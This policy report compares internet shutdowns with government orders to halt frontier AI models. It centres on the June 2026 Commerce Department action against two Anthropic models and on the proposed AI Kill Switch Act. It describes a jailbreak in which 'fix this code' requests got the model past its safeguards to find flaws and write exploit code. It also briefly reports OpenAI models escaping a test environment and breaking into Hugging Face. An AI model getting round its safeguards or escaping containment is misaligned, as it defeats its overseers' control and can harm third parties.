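# How far internet shutdowns are a precedent for government power to halt frontier AI

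## Network shutdowns, AI shutdown orders and the comparison between them

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or communication services for a place, a group or a platform, usually on a government's order. Governments have imposed hundreds over the past decade, mostly during conflict and protest. Some governments now claim or seek a similar power over artificial intelligence. On 12 June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Six weeks later two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order emergency action against large AI models. It would create a shutdown authority, a legal power for a public body to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI model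 by order.

Governments have a long record of shutting down networks, and it shows how they have used that power once they had it. How much of this record applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of shutdown order are, which is partly a matter of how each order works.

### How a government cuts off a network

In most countries private companies run much of the network, so a shutdown usually begins with an order to licence holders. In January 2026, for example, two days before Uganda's general election, the Uganda Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, directed all licensed mobile operators and internet providers to suspend public access, on the advice of a security committee (*Temporary suspension of public internet access and mobile services*, 2026). Business Times Uganda's *Temporary Suspension of Public Internet Access and Selected Mobile Services* reports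 that the directive covered every kind of connection, from mobile data to fibre and satellite. Operators also had to disable virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around local blocks by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. An operator that could not block selectively had to turn off its entire internet infrastructure, and one that refused risked fines and the suspension of its licence. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026) describes a short list of exemptions, which included hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms and utilities.

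The order worked within hours. Traffic at the country's internet exchange point, where local networks exchange data, fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a quarterly review by Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic worldwide. Almost no traffic flowed until late on 17 January, after the incumbent president had been declared the winner, and full service returned on 26 January. In *Press Briefing by the Executive Director*, the regulator's director, Thembo (2026), thanked the operators for their "swift compliance". The operators shut down the service themselves, and the regulator's power over them came from their licences.

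Operators carry out such orders in different ways. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, sorts the methods into eight types, the crudest of which is cutting the power or the cable. A common method is to change how traffic is routed. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. If an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no path to its customers. During a coup attempt in Gabon in January 2019, about three quarters of the country's address space became unreachable in this way. However, route changes take time to spread, and they are better suited to shutting down a whole country than a single district.

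An operator can also leave the announcements in place and discard the traffic, as Iran did in 2026. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examined two nationwide shutdowns, one from 8 to 25 January and one of 86 days that ended on 26 May. It found that 80 to 88 percent of Iranian address blocks stayed announced throughout, so anyone monitoring only the announcements would have thought the country was online. Filtering of this kind also allows exceptions. Cloudflare cites reports of approved lists of sites and of "white SIM cards" that kept selected users connected. Access does not always fully recover when a blackout ends. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that after the January shutdown, traffic stood at a quarter of its earlier level and international access had become a monitored privilege.

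Other methods are narrower. Authorities can disable mobile data but leave voice calls and fixed broadband working, which still cuts off most users where people mainly go online by phone. They can also throttle connections, slowing them until they are useless. Togo throttled connections from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, after protests against a new constitution.

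Togo also blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and other services, some for as long as three months. A platform block like this leaves the rest of the internet working. An internet provider can impose one through the domain name system, which turns a service's name into a numerical address, by returning a false address so that the app cannot find its company's servers. Another method is a filtering device that drops traffic to listed destinations. Björksten notes that both methods tend to be patchy when each provider has to apply them separately, and that a VPN defeats most filtering. Discarding all of a network's traffic leaves users with few ways around the block except a satellite link or other separate infrastructure.

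### How many shutdowns there are

The most widely used count comes from Access Now and the coalition of civil society groups it works with. Its report on 2025, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio), lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar (95) and India (65) account for just over half of the 2025 total. Seventy-five of the shutdowns, in 33 countries, were still in effect at the start of 2026. People in 100 countries have experienced at least one shutdown since tracking began in 2016.

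These totals are minimums, because some cases go unreported, and the coalition revises past years as new cases come to light. The rise of nine between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a trend, although the general level is hard to dispute. The coalition's unit of counting is also closer to a government decision than to an outage. For example, it counted six exam-season shutdowns in Iraq in 2025, which comprised 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. The total also depends on how a shutdown is defined. The coalition includes blocks on messaging and social media platforms, whereas the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, treats the blocking of particular content and destinations as a separate matter.

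Björksten counts a block as an internet shutdown only if the service exists mainly for communication between people. Blocking WhatsApp therefore qualifies, while blocking Wikipedia is a different kind of censorship. By that test, an order to switch off a chatbot would not be an internet shutdown and would not enter the yearly totals. The case for learning about one kind of order from the other rests on what they share. Both involve a government, a private company that can cut off the service, and users who lose something they relied on.

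### What it means to switch off a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. To make it available to the public, the developer or a cloud provider loads copies of the file onto specialised chips in data centres. People use the model mainly by typing into an app or website, or by having their own software send requests through an application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls on another. Each request travels over the internet to the company's servers, which check the account, pass the request to a running copy of the model and send back the answer. Running a trained model is called inference. The user's phone or laptop displays the result and holds no part of the model.

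"Switching it off" can mean several things. The company can refuse customers' requests, in which case the model may keep running for its own staff. It can stop the running copies, which ends inference for everyone. Or it can cut off a single account. The AI Kill Switch Act treats these as separate actions and adds milder ones for the department to consider in its rules, including slowing inference, disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to an earlier version of the model. Slowing inference resembles throttling a network. A model-level halt, in which one named model stops while others stay available, is more like a platform block, except that the company stops the service at the source, so users can't get around it with a VPN.

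Halting a model does not require destroying it. Under the bill, a company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, so it could later load the same file and resume service. Physical force is a poor substitute for the company's cooperation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug to pull. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon urged customers there to back up their data or move their work to its other regions. A model served from several places would survive the loss of one, so stopping it everywhere takes an instruction from the company that controls all the copies.

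That control has limits. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and an order to the developer leaves those copies running. An order to a company also works only if the system has not escaped the company's control, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A government with no authority over the developer can use the older tools to block the app on its own territory, which cuts off local users but leaves the model running for the rest of the world.

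### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), criticized the Commerce Department's need to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these thresholds could change. In late November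 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats. Senators of both parties had expected in September that no AI legislation would move, including a separate kill switch bill that the Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bills that do not become law expire at the end of the Congress in which they were introduced (Library of Congress, 2020), so H.R. 9917 will have to be reintroduced unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

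### Four supposed differences

Someone who thinks the network record a poor guide to AI can point to four differences.

- A network order has to go to many operators, while an AI order goes to one of a few companies.
- A blackout takes nearly everything online away from everyone in a region. A model-level halt removes one product and leaves its competitors, and usually the same company's other models, in service.
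- Governments have mostly cut networks amid conflict and dissent. The AI bill names a safety incident as its trigger, the event or finding that must exist before an order is lawful.
- A network operator is usually a means of reaching the public. An AI company can be the target itself, because the power to shut it down gives a government leverage, something to gain from the company whether or not an order ever follows.

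These differences are "supposed" because each may be smaller than it looks, and even a real difference may not favour AI. The last one, for example, makes the AI case worse on its face.

### What counts as abuse

Abuse here means using a shutdown power, or threatening to use it, for a purpose other than countering the danger that justified granting it. This excludes honest mistakes, even expensive ones, such as when a minister halts a harmless model because they sincerely believe it is dangerous. Whether an order is an abuse also depends on why the power was granted. Six countries cut internet access in 2025 to stop cheating in exams. Such an order is an abuse if the law behind it exists for national emergencies, but if parliament wrote the law with exams in mind, the order may be bad policy that uses the power as intended. Threats count because a company may give way before anyone signs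 an order.

The risk of abuse has three parts, and a change in the law or the technology can push them in different directions.

How easily an official can misuse the power to order a shutdown depends on how many people must cooperate, what happens to them if they refuse, and what the official must prove beforehand. In Uganda, one directive backed by a threat to licences was enough to bring about a shutdown. The authorities had dismissed talk of a shutdown as "false, misleading" as recently as 5 January.

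The harm from each misuse depends on what people lose, how many lose it, for how long, and whether they have alternatives. When a government blocks one messaging app, people can use others, but a nationwide blackout can leave a family unable to call an ambulance or find a missing relative.

It is harder to judge how likely misuse is to be noticed and reversed, because showing abuse requires establishing who ordered an outage and why. When traffic from the Republic of Congo fell to near zero for about 60 hours around the March 2026 election, Cloudflare could time the drop almost to the minute, but the authorities gave no explanation. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 percent of protest-related shutdowns in 2025, excluding those in India, where the law requires authorities to publish their orders. Once abuse is shown, a court, a legislature or public pressure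 still has to reverse the shutdown. Speed matters because a reversal after the votes are counted does little more than restore the connection.

The overall risk depends on how these parts combine. A power that is easy to misuse may do limited damage if each misuse is small and somebody corrects it within days. A power that officials seldom misuse can still be dangerous if a single order does great harm and nobody can prove the motive. Detection also affects how often officials attempt misuse, because those who expect exposure have a reason not to try.

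## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The order of 12 June 2026 was the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The Commerce Department issued it by private letter, under export rules that Congress and the department had written with other technologies in mind.

### From the launch to the letter

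On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, was probably impossible. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

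Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, soon found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

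The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further detail. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

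### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send either model abroad or make it available to a "foreign person", even one inside the United States. He did not explicitly order a shutdown. The requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. He did not explain why it was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times.

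A foreign person, for this purpose, is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the company would also have had to know the legal status of everyone using the models inside the country. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models remained available.

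This explanation is Anthropic's own, and Reddie (2026) remarks in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full withdrawal may also have served a political purpose. Still, a company that let even one ineligible user through risked prosecution. The result resembled Uganda's shutdown in January, when operators that could not block selectively had to turn everything off. Anthropic's customers, however, could still use its older models.

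### The legal tool

Rozenshtein (2026) worked out the likely legal route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible technology as well as physical goods. Under their deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a federal rule.

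The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was of this type. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never issued one that covered every foreign national.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access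 to Fable an Export?* points out, Lutnick applied a rule about a defined set of countries to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The decision also had less scrutiny than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need those departments' approval and that this one had no interagency review. Four House members from both parties, including Ted Lieu, had already asked in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging.

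A more basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export at all, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have little point if Commerce already had that power. The same objection applies to the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

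Commerce could reply that access might eventually give the technology away, because a competitor can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer useful for a cyberattack could itself count as controlled technology, but that would justify controls on particular outputs, and Lutnick's letter named the models. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, but a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and not ordinary users, so it would not have taken either model offline.

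Specialists disagreed about how weak the rest of the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

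### The disputed evidence

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser, gave the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. As Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once the company had patched the jailbreak. He considered a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. Kessler later told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone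 call.

Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, they had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to a foreign entity that the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. The news outlet Semafor reported that suspected access by a China-linked group had contributed to the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

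Anthropic's 12 June statement described a much smaller problem. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. On 30 June Anthropic added a detail missing from its first statement: in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

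Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it produced patches, which they turned into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Kahn (2026), however, notes in *‘Fix this code’* that the model must find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris knows the field well, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read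 the research when she wrote.

More facts about the jailbreak might not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between asking whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and asking only whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparisons with other models matter a great deal under the first test but very little under the second. There is a serious argument for the second test, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Commerce had published no standard showing which test it used. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and some observers suspected that the government had singled the company out, which Sacks denied.

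### What users and defenders lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had had access for only three days, and they could go back to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's product. The stronger complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reported in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in one release after an earlier version, Mythos Preview, found them. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had been patched. These numbers show that the models were useful, but also that finding bugs was no longer the main limit on defenders. Krikorian names the capacity to sort and patch bugs as the scarce resource.

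Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the government to reverse the order. It had about 100 signatures on 15 June and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders, and that the models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The second point weakens the first, because defenders lose less if other products can give them similar results. The loss was probably greatest for Glasswing members, who had the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. The signatories were giving expert judgements about risk, and did not identify an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

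The order also affected allied countries. The administration had earlier approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and the new order cut them off along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

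### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Lutnick first eased the controls in a second letter, dated 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named entities and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the listed entities as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models.

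He withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) sees value in this sequence because access returned in stages and on the basis of evidence, which most laws about stopping AI don't provide for. However, outsiders could see little of that evidence. Lutnick's first letter set out how to apply for a licence, but the House members still had to ask on 18 June what criteria would bring the models back. In his second letter, he said appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's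 concerns.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not say when the tests took place, so they are not evidence of what Commerce knew on 12 June. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with computing power for testing them. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how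 easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how hard it is to find.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this moves everyday defensive work to a weaker model, and that most of the organisations that need help most will never qualify for Mythos.

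## Three views of what the network record implies for AI

The June 2026 order is a single case. Only the record of network shutdowns shows how governments use shutdown powers over many years, and people can draw opposite lessons from it.

Americans had a version of this argument in 2011. On 28 January, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, five of Egypt's internet providers shut down their networks and left only about 7 percent of the country connected, according to *Digital Hopes, Real Power*. Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper, three US senators who wanted to give their own president emergency powers over the internet, called the shutdown "totally wrong" and said Mubarak had meant to limit criticism at home, as eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011) reports. They maintained that their bill was different. Other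 writers looked at the structure of the industry instead of the motive. Egypt had no central switch, and the authorities relied on the fact that a few companies ran most of the country's telecommunications. Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'* cites an estimate that the United States, with more than 40 providers, would be "extremely resistant" to disconnection.

Few people arguing about AI shutdown powers discuss internet shutdowns. Their positions imply different answers about how worrying the network record is for AI, but those answers are this report's inferences.

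### The record overstates the risk

Supporters of a shutdown authority for AI can argue as follows.

1. A government that halts one AI model leaves other models and the rest of the internet working, whereas a blackout cuts off a whole population.
2. Officials would seldom use the power, because the law would reserve it for serious incidents and halting a popular product is costly.
3. The danger is real, and a government with no means of halting a model could not prevent some of the harm.
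4. Network shutdowns have done so much damage because they were broad and frequent, and because governments could order them without any real emergency.
5. A power without those features would do less damage even if officials sometimes abused it.

It follows that the network record makes an AI shutdown authority look more dangerous than it is.

Backers of the AI Kill Switch Act mainly stress the danger of frontier AI. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites the models behind the June order and a July incident in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, warns that frontier systems will soon give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. Lieu has also cited the unpredictability of AI agents, which take actions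 as well as answer questions. He once had an agent pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, which published it. He gave the agent a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with the contents of his real one.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that AI systems do not yet seize computers on their own and defy shutdown, and argued for mandatory monitoring instead of a kill switch (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His objection to the bill is weakened by the fact that a government might also want to halt a model that people are misusing, even if the model would stop as soon as its developer turned it off.

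The sponsors also promise that the government would match its response to the severity of the incident. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power for cases where a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Narrow halts are technically possible. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention can block a single internet address or disconnect one chip, and advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. It adds that an agent that escaped without its developer noticing might require broader and more disruptive action. The official who orders a halt therefore decides how narrow it is, unless the law requires it to be narrower.

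Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives some support to the claim that halts would be rare. He says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that nobody has much incentive to use a kill switch, since shutting down a system harms competitiveness and disrupts operations. Vermeer was worried that people would fail to use a switch when they needed to. The same harms would discourage casual use, but they fall mainly on the company and its customers, so an official who wants to punish the company might welcome them.

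Some supporters want a government to prepare long before an emergency. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI. The authority could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) supports starting early because governments may not take the danger seriously enough to consider a halt until an emergency has begun. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they could also lose the ability to restrain AI altogether. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few.

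Barnett and Scher consider the risk of authoritarian control from their proposal relatively small. But the fear they address is that someone could use unilateral control of advanced AI to rule by force or fraud, not that an official will use the off switch against a company or its users. The halt they propose would be global, would cover all dangerous development and deployment, and could last for decades. Their proposal therefore contradicts the premise that halts would be small, though it supports the premise that the danger is real.

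The same tension appears among the bill's supporters. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a campaign group that endorsed the bill, imagines a regulator who receives evidence of an imminent emergency and has to stop several companies at once. Such an order would remove many of the alternatives that make halting a model tolerable. The group's founder also backed Labour MP Alex Sobel's May 2026 proposal to let British ministers turn off data centres as well as models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch by mid-September.

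Voters seem to like the general idea. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. But voters who want companies to have this ability may not trust a cabinet secretary to decide when they must use it, and the worry about abuse is about that decision.

### The record understates the risk

The opposing argument starts from the small number of companies that a government would have to control.

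1. An official can misuse a power more easily when fewer people have to go along with it.
2. To stop the leading AI models, a government needs the obedience of only a handful of companies, and each can stop its own model everywhere at once.
3. People get information and opinions from AI models, so officials have a motive to influence what the companies' products tell them.
4. The evidence that a model is dangerous is technical and often secret, which makes it hard for the public to tell an emergency from a pretext.
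5. Governments have repeatedly used network shutdowns against their critics, although they had to bring many operators into line and could not easily claim a technical danger.

If all five hold, an AI shutdown authority will be easier to abuse than the powers used to shut down the internet, and the record of internet shutdowns understates the risk.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has stated the worry about abuse most clearly. In an analysis, it argues that more safeguards are necessary "when a decision by one government official can silence entire models". Cato treats AI tools as a form of speech because they reflect their developers' choices and help users express themselves. In its view, the June order restricted speech more than officials usually do when they press a company about particular statements. Cato was writing about that order and the Great American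 Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Its argument reasonably applies to their bill, which would also give one official the decision, but Cato objected to existing executive powers as much as new ones.

The draft would have the Commerce Secretary study "jawboning", in which officials pressure private companies to change what they publish. Cato wanted a duty to disclose such communications instead. FIRE, a US free speech organisation, describes an official who threatened to sue a company over its chatbot's answers. The official never sued, but FIRE has no doubt that the threat put considerable pressure on the company to revise them. The case involved no shutdown power, but it supports the premise about motive because the official cared what a chatbot told people and was willing to threaten the company over it.

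The fear of government abuse is older than any of these bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) warned of it while arguing for regulation of the most capable models, so the fear is compatible with support for regulation.

Much of the published criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act concerns security, and the history of governments shutting down networks has little bearing on those arguments. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The next year, a researcher discovered that outsiders could exploit that access. The fear is that criminals or foreign states would do the same with a shutdown mechanism. A group of lawyers and technologists argues in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday.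 It will cause it* (2026) that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. TJ Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle but told Computer Weekly that someone could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order.

Some of the same critics do raise concerns about official discretion. The CyberScoop article argues that the bill would give CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, too much freedom to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk, and would reinforce European fears that Washington could shut down American technology at will. Marlin adds that nobody has settled who decides, how quickly, or what happens when a false alarm takes down something important. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, goes furthest, with a headline saying the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The bill lists triggering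 events, so that complaint is fair only if officials can interpret them loosely.

An even more damaging objection may be Marlin's, that criminals can run open-weight or foreign models that no US order reaches, so the bill "controls providers, not crime". If he is right, the government would have more control over companies that already obey the law than over the people most likely to cause harm, which leaves smaller benefits to weigh against the risk of abuse. The objection is weaker when the danger comes from a leading company's newest model, because for a time that model exists only on servers the company controls.

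The small number of frontier AI companies does not necessarily make a power to halt them easy to abuse. A government would have fewer people to persuade, but each company is rich, has lawyers and can speak to the public. A mobile operator that depends on a government licence is less able to resist, even if it is one of many. The number of companies therefore matters less than whether any of them could withstand the consequences of refusing.

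### The design of the power decides

A person can reject both conclusions and still think the network record is worth studying.

1. The risk of abuse depends mainly on who may order a halt, what they must show first, how long the order lasts and who can overturn it.
2. Network shutdowns differ widely on these points, and so do the possible ways of halting an AI model.
3. A general comparison of networks with AI therefore leaves out most of what determines the risk.
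4. US lawmakers have not yet settled these points for AI.

On this view, the comparison misleads in both directions. Lawmakers can learn from the network record which rules have failed, but they cannot use it to judge whether an AI shutdown authority is dangerous until they have decided what that authority will be.

Perez gives the fullest account of a stop as an institution as well as a device. He asks four questions about any power to stop something: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is visible, the button stops one machine, and anyone present may press it without special knowledge.

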